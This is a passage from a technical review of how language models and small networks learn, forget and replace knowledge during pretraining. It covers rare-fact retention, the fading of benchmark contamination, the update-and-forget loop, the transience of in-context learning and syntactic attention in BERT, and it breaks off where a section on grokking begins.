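The argument depends mostly on step 4. Retraining confirms that step in the small network trained on animals and plants. In language models, the evidence comes from very small models, and nobody has checked the estimated changes of sign by removing the tokens and retraining. Step 3 shows that the classical formula is not guaranteed to be accurate in a neural network, but does not show that its errors are large.

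The best argument for final-checkpoint methods is that they suit a developer who plans to continue training a finished model. That developer needs to know how examples would affect the model now, not how they affected it a million steps ago, so the current gradients and curvature are the right things to measure. Lee and colleagues agree that, where the classical assumptions hold, their covariance approaches the classical influence as the amount of data grows. The classical methods can also take less compute on large datasets, because they need to make the compute-intensive estimate of curvature only once.

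A similar defence applies to methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's estimated effects over many checkpoints. Helpful and harmful effects can cancel in the sum, but that isn't an error if someone wants to know the total. Lee and colleagues accept that these sums may be accurate, but object that a total can hide when in training an example mattered. An example with effects of −5 and +5 gets the same total as one that had no effect.

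This defence justifies using a final score for decisions about the finished model and for estimates of total effect, but not as evidence of how the model learned something. To find out whether "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", a researcher must either use checkpoints from the period when the network was still learning what animals have in common or retrain it without "dog" during that period.

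## Rare material that is learned, forgotten and learned again

Common words occur in almost every batch, but a rare fact may appear once and then not again for thousands of steps. The updates in between come from other text, and any update whose gradient opposes the fact's gradient can raise the loss on the fact. Whether the model learns the fact depends on how much it gains from each encounter and how much of that gain is left when the fact next appears.

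### What one encounter adds and how it fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both quantities by adding invented facts to ordinary training text. (They are a different group from Chang, Tu and Bergen.) They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars led by a politician named Zorgon. They then resumed pretraining from checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a public predecessor of Olmo 3. They inserted 40 passages ten times each word for word, 100 steps apart, another 40 ten times each in different wordings, and the other 40 once. Each batch held about 4 million tokens, so a passage was a tiny part of it.

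For each passage, the researchers prepared 15 sentences with the ending removed. Five were copied from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine facts from different parts of it. After each training step, they measured the log probability the model assigned to the missing endings.

The log probability rose within a few steps of each insertion and then fell, but usually not all the way back, so the next insertion started from a higher level. The gain was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined facts. The first insertion of a passage added the most, and later ones each added about the same smaller amount.

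To describe the fall, the researchers defined retention as the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last insertion. It is 1 at the peak and 0 when the log probability is back where it was before the first insertion. Retention fell along a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of time:

retention at t₂ ≈ retention at t₁ − a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁).

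If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, so most of the forgetting happens soon after the encounter. The paper calls this pattern a power law, although a straight line against log time is strictly a logarithmic decay.

The 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens would lose its gain on sentences copied from repeated passages after about 105 billion more tokens, or 25,000 steps, according to a line fitted to the decay. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that there is a "learnability threshold" of this kind. If a fact returns at longer intervals than the threshold, each gain disappears before the next one, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. This is still a hypothesis, but it would help to explain why language models know so little about obscure subjects. The researchers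 followed the decay for only about 1,500 steps after the insertions ended, so the 25,000-step figure is a long extrapolation. They also didn't check whether the models could state the facts in generated text.

### Effects of model size, wording and batch size

The larger model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the smaller one did. More pretraining did not increase this gain, which was similar at checkpoints of about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, even when all three used the same learning rate. The exception was the 1-billion-parameter model's earliest checkpoint, where gains and losses were too erratic to fit. A model trained on more text therefore knows more facts because it has been exposed to more of them, more often, not because it learns faster from each exposure.

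Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than rewording it, even on the reworded test sentences, but the gains from repeated passages faded faster in the larger model. By 2,000 steps, the gains from repeated and reworded passages were similar. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that this faster fading may help explain why removing duplicate text from training data improves models. Their figures for the smaller model don't show the same difference. The table gives the decay constant a at the 500-billion-token checkpoints. A higher value means faster forgetting.

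| Test sentences | 7 billion parameters, repeated passages | 7 billion, reworded passages | 1 billion, repeated passages | 1 billion, reworded passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Combining facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The repeated and reworded passages also covered different subjects, which may explain some of the gap in the larger model.

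Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 shortened the estimated time to complete forgetting from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Most of this 37-fold drop occurred because the model makes 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text. Measured in updates, the time fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000.

### Test questions that fade from memory

The same fading affects the evaluation of language models. Web text often contains questions from public tests, and a model trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen questions, a problem called contamination. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added questions from seven standard tests to the training text of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Each question appeared between 4 and 144 times. The researchers compared the models' accuracy on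 these questions with their accuracy on 10,000 questions left out of the training text.

Contamination had a large effect when training was short. A 774-million-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the influential Chinchilla paper recommended, answered 49% of unseen questions correctly, 65% of those it had seen four times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. But many recent models train on more than ten times the recommended amount. With longer training, at 15 times that amount, the smallest model did no measurably better on questions it had seen 12 times during training than on unseen ones.

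To confirm that forgetting was responsible, Bordt and colleagues put all the contamination into one early stretch of training. The 124-million-parameter model still did better on the contaminated questions after another 2.5 billion tokens, but its advantage in accuracy had disappeared after about 12.5 billion, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

Earlier work had suggested that forgetting stops before it is complete. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found that models forget memorised text more and more slowly, until the amount they remember levels off at a baseline. It also found that larger models memorise more, and can memorise a larger part of the data before they overfit. Bordt and colleagues suspected that the baseline came from training on the same text many times. They repeated their own experiment, but after the contamination they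 trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The advantage then levelled off above zero. New text seems to make the forgetting complete, probably because further training on data the model already fits changes its weights very little.

The advantage also depended on when the questions appeared. It was largest for questions spread evenly over the whole of training, smaller for those concentrated near the end, and smallest for those that appeared mostly near the start. A model apparently retains more from widely spaced repetitions than from the same number clustered late in training, even though the late ones are more recent.

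Bordt and colleagues inserted four tests into OLMo's training data at an intermediate checkpoint, repeating each question four times. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these tests rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 25,000 more training steps. On two of the tests no significant gain remained, and on the other two accuracy was still about 2 points higher. The 1-billion-parameter model's forgetting curve had nearly the same shape, but the larger model, which has 5.9 times as many parameters, needed 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much. Two models aren't enough to establish a law, but they suggest that larger models retain what they learn for longer. The decay constants of Chang, Park and colleagues don't settle whether this is true.

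Part of this fading comes from the optimizer. Developers usually shrink all the weights very slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the existing weights by 0.99997, so only 5% of an update's direct contribution remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues continued training the contaminated model with four decay settings. Stronger decay made the model forget faster, and in all four cases it forgot faster than the shrinking alone would cause. It also forgot without any weight decay, so later updates must overwrite some of what it learned.

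Bordt and colleagues then applied the same calculation to published training settings. In OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, almost nothing remains of the direct contributions from the first 40% of training. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same is true of the first 10%, assuming a decay setting of 0.1. They infer that these models have probably forgotten the particular texts they saw in those periods. But an early update also affects every later one, as the early attention patterns did in Zucchet and colleagues' models, and this influence can last long after the update itself has faded. Bordt and colleagues warn against extending their results to random strings or private information, which a model may forget differently from test questions.

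### How repeated exposures add up

A simple calculation shows why the interval between encounters matters so much. Suppose each exposure raises the log probability of a fact by g, and a fraction r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. If s is the gain left just before one exposure, the gain left just before the next is

next s = r × (s + g).

Starting from zero, s rises towards rg ÷ (1 − r) and then stops.

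| Fraction that survives, r | Level just before an exposure, in the long run | Exposures needed to get 90% of the way there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25g | 2 |
| 0.5 | g | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9g | 22 |
| 0.95 | 19g | 45 |

Suppose each exposure adds 0.5 bits and the model needs a gain of 6 bits to give the right answer. With r = 0.95, the gain passes 6 bits after 20 exposures and levels off at 9.5. With r = 0.9, it levels off at 4.5 bits, so the model never learns the fact, even though part of each gain survives until the next exposure. The learnability threshold is therefore shorter than the time to complete forgetting, and it depends on how large a gain the answer requires.

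The calculation assumes that the accumulated gain always shrinks by the same fraction, but measured gains fade quickly at first and slowly later. On the line fitted to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, about 35% of a gain remains after 1,000 steps. With r = 0.35 and exposures 1,000 steps apart, the calculation gives a long-run level of 0.54g. If each gain instead fades separately along the fitted line, the level is about 2.4g, because older gains keep contributing.

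The rule makes two other unrealistic assumptions. It keeps the gain g constant, although g has to shrink as the probability approaches 1. It also treats everything between exposures as a source of loss, although related text can help the model keep a fact or even recover it, as with the unseen tokens that models forgot and relearned in the runs of Chang, Tu and Bergen.

### Which features a small model leaves out

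Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, use retention to explain why large models can do things that small ones never learn. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = L₀ + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

Unlimited data removes the last term of the formula but not the middle one. With the published α of about 0.46, a model ten times larger has a middle term about a third as large. If the formula continues to hold, which the researchers note is not certain, a small model cannot remove some of the loss that a large model can, however much text it sees.

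To find out which part that is, they built an artificial problem out of 32 tasks. In each task, a network receives a list of random numbers and has to compute targets from them. Each target depends on a particular direction in the input, which the researchers call a feature, and no two tasks share any features. The network first compresses the input into N numbers and uses a separate output layer for each task, so all the tasks compete for the same N numbers.

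Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest total loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

A feature's strength is how much keeping it reduces the network's loss on the task. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another the remaining 5%, and the j-th feature of each has a strength of 1/j².

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
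|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequent task, first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| 2 | Frequent task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Frequent task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Frequent task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| 6 | Frequent task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network with four places uses all of them for the frequent task and does no better than chance on the rare one. Adding a fifth place removes about 61% of the rare task's loss. The rare task's second feature ranks tenth, so the network needs ten places to keep it. Raising the rare task's share of the examples to 15% would also help, because its first feature would then rank third and a network with three places would learn it.

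In the experiments, the networks' losses closely matched this ranking. The researchers usually trained for 100,000 steps, but even when they extended some runs to a million, performance on the tasks that a network had no room for stayed near chance. They also made some tasks more complex by spreading their strength over more features. Task frequency alone then no longer predicted the order, because a strong feature of a rare task could have a higher utility than a weak feature of a common one.

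### The update-and-forget loop

The ranking describes the end point of training, but a network has difficulty reaching it when a task makes up only a small fraction of one per cent of the examples. Huang and colleagues therefore examined how training on common tasks changes the shared weights between two examples of a rare one.

Their first result is that the size of the common tasks' combined gradient can't exceed a bound proportional to the square root of the signal the network has not yet captured from those tasks. The more completely a network learns the common tasks, the less they can move its weights. In the example above, a network that devotes four places to the frequent task leaves a weighted signal of about 0.21 uncaptured, and one that devotes 16 places leaves about 0.058, so the larger network's bound is about half as high.

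This result gives only an upper limit. Once a network of any size has found the best features for the common tasks, their average gradient is exactly zero, even if the network has no room for much of the signal. A second result better explains why a small network can't retain a rare feature. If the feature's utility is lower than that of the weakest common feature in the network, training on the common tasks will move the weights back after every rare example. In the example, the rare feature has a utility of 0.05, so it can displace the frequent task's fifth feature (0.038) but not its fourth (0.059).

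The smallest case is a network with one neuron and two tasks that require it to point in perpendicular directions. The neuron normally points in the common task's direction. A rare example turns it by a small angle, and each common example then multiplies that angle by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, 36% of the turn remains after 50 common examples and less than 2% after 200. These percentages are the values of r in the earlier calculation, so a rare task that appears once every 200 steps gets almost no benefit from its previous appearance. The researchers call this cycle an update-and-forget loop.

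To separate the effect of the gap between appearances of the rarest task from that of its frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the task for a fixed number of steps and then added all the missed examples to one batch. Its overall frequency was about 6 in 10,000 in every run. Each of these batches contained about 20 rare examples when the gap was 64 steps and about 390 when it was 1,280 steps. By the end of training, networks of every width had retained less of the rare task when the gaps were longer, but the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. Their representation of the task improved after each batch of rare examples and then fell back almost to zero, while wide networks kept enough of it to improve further with the next batch.

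Longer gaps in this experiment also mean fewer updates on rare examples. A batch with 390 rare examples produces one step, and the optimizer limits the size of that step, so it may teach the network less than 20 batches with 20 rare examples each. Long gaps could therefore lower the final scores somewhat even without forgetting. The recorded decline between batches, and the fact that wide networks avoided most of it, are better evidence of repeated forgetting and relearning than the final scores are.

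### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example of the comparison task has two of these tokens, then a third that shows whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller. The other task was addition modulo 100, where the answer is the last two digits of the sum. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model could pass the test only by working out the hidden order or the addition rule.

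The frequency of a task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Over a run of 50,000 batches, the lowest frequency gives about 5,000 examples, enough to show each training pair once. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did, and could apply them to pairs not seen in training. In modular addition, only larger models with frequent enough examples went from memorising the training pairs to following the rule. At the same average frequency, inserting the examples in groups, such as 100 every 100 batches, led to a higher loss on the task than inserting one per batch.

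A model that had learned the comparison task internally represented the order of the 100 tokens along a single direction. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from another example changed the model's answer as predicted in 96% of cases, which is strong evidence that the model used this direction to answer. Larger models, and models trained on the task more often, represented the order more clearly.

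Finally, the researchers examined gradients on a group of neurons that are important for the comparison task. They compared the direction of each batch's gradient with that of the gradient of the loss on all 10,000 pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On batches that contained the task, the average similarity was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model.

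For the gradient from ordinary text alone, the average similarity was almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. Huang and colleagues interpret this as interference. The positive average doesn't fit that interpretation well, because by the dot-product rule a step in a direction with positive similarity lowers the loss on the task. The large spread is better evidence of interference, because it means that ordinary text pushes these neurons by very different amounts from batch to batch, and this random variation can hide a weak signal. However, model size alone would be expected to cause some difference in spread, because random directions overlap less in more dimensions.

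### Retention, capacity and sample efficiency

Older and simpler explanations of why larger models learn more are based on limits to what a small model can represent. Models of modest size learned each invented task when its examples were frequent enough, so they can represent the tasks individually. But a small model may still lack the capacity for all of them together. The ranking by utility describes this kind of limit. It gives the best solution that N places allow, so even a perfect training method that prevented all forgetting would leave the rare task out of a network with too few places.

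The update-and-forget loop is therefore partly the way a shortage of capacity appears during training, not a separate cause. An experiment could distinguish interference from a shortage of capacity in language models by protecting a small model's rare-task features from later updates. If the model then learned the rare task without getting worse at common text, interference had been the obstacle. If it got worse at common text by a corresponding amount, the model was short of capacity.

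Another explanation is that large models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example, and that small ones would catch up with more data. The larger gains that Chang, Park and colleagues measured in the 7-billion-parameter model support this, as do some of Huang and colleagues' results. When batches contained at least ten examples of the comparison task, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it once they had reached the same loss on general text. Larger models only got there sooner. But at one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another, and their loss on the task stopped falling.

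These plateaus suggest that more data alone isn't enough for a small model, at least over 50,000 steps, but they don't show that poor retention is the reason. In the simple recurrence, the long-run level is proportional to g, so a model that gains too little from each example will also stop short of learning the task, even if it forgets no faster than a larger one. The direct evidence for the retention explanation is that larger models lose less between exposures, both in the artificial tasks and in the OLMo models of Bordt and colleagues. Small changes in r can also matter more than large changes in g. Raising r from 0.9 to just under 0.95 doubles the long-run level, as does doubling g.

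Huang and colleagues regard the three explanations as complementary and don't claim that theirs is complete. They tested only two invented tasks in language models, at frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns. They couldn't vary complexity because it is hard to define for natural tasks, and they didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for much longer than usual. They suggest making an important task more frequent in the data before making the model larger, which follows from all three explanations.

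### Recovery before a document returns

In the cases described so far, a gain fades until the model sees the material again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found a case in which the gain returns before then. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten updates on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order and measured the loss on every article after training on each one.

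On the first pass, the loss on the first article fell while the model trained on it and then rose as the model moved on, as usual. On the second pass, the loss rose only until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since training on it. The other articles showed the same pattern. When the researchers shuffled the order on each pass, an article's loss kept rising until that article came up again.

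The model never saw two articles together, so it couldn't have learned from the text which one comes next. Yang and colleagues propose that neighbouring articles develop similar representations because the model repeatedly trains on them in succession, so an update on one also helps with the others. In support, they found that training on an article lowered the loss on the one before it almost as much as on the one after it, which a memory for the sequence would not explain. The weights moved in a slowly tightening spiral, one turn per pass, so near the end of a pass they approached the point they had been at when the model last trained on the first article.

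Recovery was strongest in the largest models and much weaker in the 160-million-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter one. It also occurred in networks with random starting weights, though less strongly, and in some image models. More updates per article increased it, while longer articles reduced it. It still occurred when the researchers hid some words at random or shifted which part of each article they used.

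The loss on the article falls while the model trains only on other articles, so neither a constant value of r below 1 nor logarithmic decay can produce this curve. Both describe the average effect of unrelated updates, but a fixed order makes the updates just before an article's return related to that article.

Yang and colleagues' simple mathematical model reproduces the recovery, but they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why language models show it more strongly than other networks. The training conditions are also very unlike those of pretraining, in which each batch mixes many documents, the order is random and most text appears only once or a few times. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt the decay curves measured in OLMo as descriptions of shuffled training. But a decay rate measured with one order of data may not apply to another, particularly in later stages of training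 where a developer repeats a small collection of documents in a fixed sequence.

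## Early solutions that are given up later in pretraining

A model can stop using a whole method of prediction (a solution), even one that worked, because training has produced another. This differs from forgetting a rare fact, which the model could still use. A solution can disappear for three reasons.

| Reason | Loss on the training text during the change | What would preserve the old solution |
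|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a better solution | Falls clearly | Only something that blocks the better solution |
| Competition from a rival of similar value | Changes very little | A small change in the data, the network or the training settings |
| Lost support in the data | The old solution stops paying off because the training text has changed | Restoring the earlier data |

The n-gram stages are a clear case of replacement, because the average loss falls as the model moves from one to the next. Lost support should be rare in the main stage of pretraining, where every batch comes from the same shuffled pool. Replacement and competition are harder to tell apart, because over millions of steps even a tiny difference in loss can determine which solution survives.

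### Implausible text that small models predict better

Larger models give more probability than smaller ones to nearly all human writing, so they must give less to some other text. Xia and colleagues first tried to construct such text by hand for the OPT models. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in subtitles with random ones, but the larger models still had lower perplexity, even when every token was random. The researchers suggest that larger models adapt better to the preceding context. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were not less probable under the larger models either.

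They then used two models to generate the text. At each position, they took the 125-million-parameter model's probability for every possible next token and subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for the same token. They discarded the negative results and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Here is an invented example with three possible tokens.

| Next token | 125 million parameters | 30 billion parameters | Difference | Probability used |
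|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| great | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| gloomy | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The smaller model's own first choice, "good", drops out because the larger model gives it even more probability.

Each text started with the first five tokens of a real document and continued for 50 more. After "Fortunately, the day wasn't all", one continuation began "that great. The sun was setting and the sun was falling." The grammar is fine, but hardly anyone would write "fortunately" about a disappointing day. Other samples were fluent but had little connection to any real situation. Xia and colleagues infer that small models already handle the form of language well and larger ones mainly add other kinds of knowledge.

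The perplexity of these texts increased with model size across all six OPT models, including the four that were not used to generate them. The final GPT-Neo models, a separate family trained on different data, showed the same trend, so a quirk of the OPT training data is unlikely to explain it.

Xia and colleagues also followed the texts through training. The texts' perplexity fell in the 125-million-parameter model and rose in the larger ones, though in the 1.3-billion-parameter model it fell before it rose. They conclude that all the models first learn to give such texts more probability, and that the larger models later give them less while the smallest does not.

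The paper describes the early fall only for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, so there is little evidence for it in the largest models. The first checkpoint of the 1.3-billion-parameter model came after about 2 billion tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the three largest, so a short early fall in those three could have ended before their first checkpoint. The method also produces some of the contrast between the two generating models, because it selects tokens that one ends up predicting better than the other. That objection doesn't apply to the reversal in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

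This is most likely a case of replacement, because the larger models moved probability away from implausible continuations while their predictions of human text improved, and the data came from the same collection throughout. But the experiment measured only outputs, so it cannot show whether the models gave up one particular internal method or gradually corrected many separate predictions.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

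In-context learning means using information in the input to handle a new task, without changing the weights. In-weights learning means relying on information that training has stored in the weights. For example, a model needs in-context learning to explain an invented word that is defined in the prompt, and in-weights learning to name the capital of France when the prompt contains only the question.

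In-context learning and memorisation can compete when either is enough to solve a task. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) created this situation in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters. Their main experiment had 1,600 characters with 20 images each. Every training sequence contained eight labelled images followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels.

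Two tests distinguished the methods. In one, the context assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random to two characters, so stored labels were useless and guessing gave 50% accuracy. In the other, no character in the context matched the final image, so the network had to use labels stored in its weights.

Accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling and did not show that an ability was disappearing. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

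In-context learning faded in networks of every depth tested. Several other changes affected how strongly it developed or how long it lasted:

- More characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. More images of each character also raised the peak, up to a point, but made the decline steeper.
- Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed both the rise and the fall. With a very uneven distribution, in-context learning never appeared.
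- Wider networks had higher peaks and slower declines.
- A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline altogether, at least for the length of these runs. Too strong a penalty brought it back.

Singh and colleagues think width helps mainly by reducing competition for space inside the network, rather than by making the network better at in-context learning. When they trained networks on data that only one of the two methods could solve, extra width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning. Shrinking only the weights of the feed-forward layers or the image encoder also slowed the decline, while shrinking only the attention weights did not. This supports the same account, because earlier research had linked feed-forward layers to stored facts.

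It is still unclear why a network would give up a method that already labels the images correctly. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never puts all its weight on the matching image, so a method that depends on a match always leaves a little uncertainty. If one method gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.999, both are always correct, but their losses are about 0.0145 and 0.0014 bits, and gradient descent continues to reduce that difference. The 2023 paper did not test this explanation, under which in-context learning is replaced by a method that works about as well.

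### How the competing methods help each other

A later paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), identifies the rival strategy more precisely. It reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning in a network with only two attention layers. Each sequence now has two labelled images followed by a third image to label.

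The method that took over, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning, uses the weights to decide which of the labels in the context belongs to the final image. Unlike pure in-weights learning, it needs the correct label to be in the context. The network did little better than chance when that label was missing, but it could answer when the label was present, even next to the wrong image.

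Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24 and character Y always has label 25. The table shows how each method labels a final image of X.

| Labels in the context | In-context learning | Context-constrained in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| X is 24, Y is 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | Guesses |
| Two other characters, one of them with label 24 | Guesses | 24 |
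| X is 25, Y is 24 (swapped) | 25 | 24 |

On sequences with swapped labels, the network's answers shifted gradually from the in-context label to the trained one. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences into training.

In-context learning in this network is a form of induction. A head in the first layer copies information about each image to the label after it. A head in the second layer then finds the label whose image resembles the final image and copies that label to the output. When the other method takes over, the first-layer heads mostly switch from attending to the previous position to attending to their own, but the second layer still finds a label and copies it.

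Singh and colleagues confirmed this by mixing parts of different checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint the final version of the second layer, each behaved almost as it had with its own, except those from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The shift from one method to the other therefore happens in the first layer.

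Because the two methods share a second layer, learning one can help with learning the other. A network trained on sequences with randomly assigned labels, a task that only in-context learning can solve, made very slow progress. It learned quickly when given a fixed second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training.

That second layer had once supported in-context learning, which might explain why it was useful. The researchers therefore repeated the test with networks trained only on sequences that require the context-constrained method. Second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still helped. Earlier and later ones did not, probably because the earlier ones had not yet formed and the later ones had become too specialised. In a further test, networks that had already mastered the context-constrained method never developed in-context learning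 after they were switched to the ordinary data.

In-context learning appears, on this account, because it is useful, lies close to the path towards the final method and forms faster. A small mathematical model shows how it can then disappear. Let E₁ be the error of in-context learning and E₂ the error of the context-constrained method, and let a and d be the first-layer parts that each one needs. In simplified notation,

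loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × (size of a)² × (size of d)².

Both errors also depend on shared parts, which represent the second layer. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, and μ is a small handicap for in-context learning. In the simulation, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so a forms first.

Once E₁ reaches zero, the first term is still μ × E₂, so gradient descent keeps improving d. When E₂ also approaches zero, the product is near zero whatever the value of E₁. Only the penalty then affects a, and it shrinks a to zero. If μ is zero, the first term is zero once E₁ is, so gradient descent stops improving d and the model keeps the faster method.

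This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning. In the ordinary data, the matching image in the context is a different drawing of the same character. Singh and colleagues made it identical to the final image, which removes the difficulty of matching. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. In a 12-layer network, it had begun to decline with the ordinary data but showed no sign of declining with the identical images during the experiment.

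Such a small change would be unlikely to preserve a clearly inferior solution, so this is the best evidence in this section that solutions of similar value compete. Their value is similar only on the training task, though. Outside that task, losing in-context learning is a large loss because the network can no longer handle new labels.

### How closely these experiments resemble large-scale pretraining

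These set-ups differ from pretraining in ways that make fading more likely. By 20 million sequences, the two-layer network had been trained on each of its 256,000 images over 200 times on average, far more often than most pretraining text is repeated, so it had many chances to memorise the labels. The images' labels also never change, so the network can eventually do the whole task from its weights. Ordinary documents, however, keep introducing names and facts that a model cannot get from its weights, like the software called fastlane in the earlier example.

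In their 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues point out that text also has a very large number of different items, which are very unevenly distributed, and that both properties delayed fading in their experiments. The usual weight decay might also delay it. They repeated the experiment with groups of word representations from Meta's LLaMA models in place of images, and in-context learning still faded wherever it appeared. But this was the same labelling task with different inputs, and neither paper trained a language model on ordinary text.

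The OPT models provide some evidence against a general decline. Xia and colleagues tested their checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt. Average accuracy was closely related to overall perplexity in models of every size, so it tended to improve during training. The test doesn't measure only in-context learning, because a model may get just the format from the solved examples and the answer from its weights. An average over 74 tasks could also hide a decline on some of them.

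The experiments show that a transformer can lose in-context learning while its training loss improves, but they do not show that large language models are likely to lose this ability during normal pretraining.

### Syntactic attention and the method it displaces

Competition can also decide what a model learns in the first place. In BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They measured it by finding the best head for each type of relation and counting how often the word it attended to most was the correct grammatical partner.

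In three training runs, this score jumped at about the same time, during a steep fall in loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, accuracy on the BLiMP sentence pairs also rose suddenly. The jumps remained when continuous scores replaced right-or-wrong answers, so they were not caused by right-or-wrong scoring.

The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but it does not prove it. Across 25 public BERT runs, those with more syntactic attention were no better at BLiMP. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the attention during training by adding a term to the loss:

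new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks for which the models received further training.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
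| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven percentage points and prevented the sudden improvement. Compared with the correlation, this is much better evidence that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, matters for grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty used to suppress it may also have affected related parts of the network. Encouraging syntactic attention worsened the loss and the GLUE score and did not improve BLiMP accuracy.

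The suppressed models began to improve suddenly at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual jump. They seem to have learned another method, which relies more on the content of distant words and less on nearby ones. Chen and colleagues argue that this method competes with syntactic attention and that ordinary training gives it too little chance to develop.

Brief suppression was meant to give it that chance. The loss fell from 1.77 to 1.75, a small but statistically significant gain, while the differences in GLUE and BLiMP were not significant. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at this point in training, which may make the gain look larger than it is. The advantage was not significant in longer runs.

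The timing of the penalty mattered more than these small gains suggest. Models did worst when the researchers removed it at about 6,000 steps, while the models were switching to the other method. When the researchers kept the penalty longer, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred. One method can therefore block another for the rest of the observed training, much as extra weight on induction tokens could delay or prevent induction heads.

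None of the three reasons applies to syntactic attention in ordinary BERT training, because the model keeps it. Ordinary training may instead prevent the other method from developing fully. Even so, the jump in syntactic attention at first lowered accuracy on some individual BLiMP tests, although most improved soon afterwards.

### Grokking and its reversal

A network sometimes memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time and then suddenly learns the general rule. Researchers call this grokking. It typically occurs in small networks trained with many passes over a limited set of arithmetic problems.

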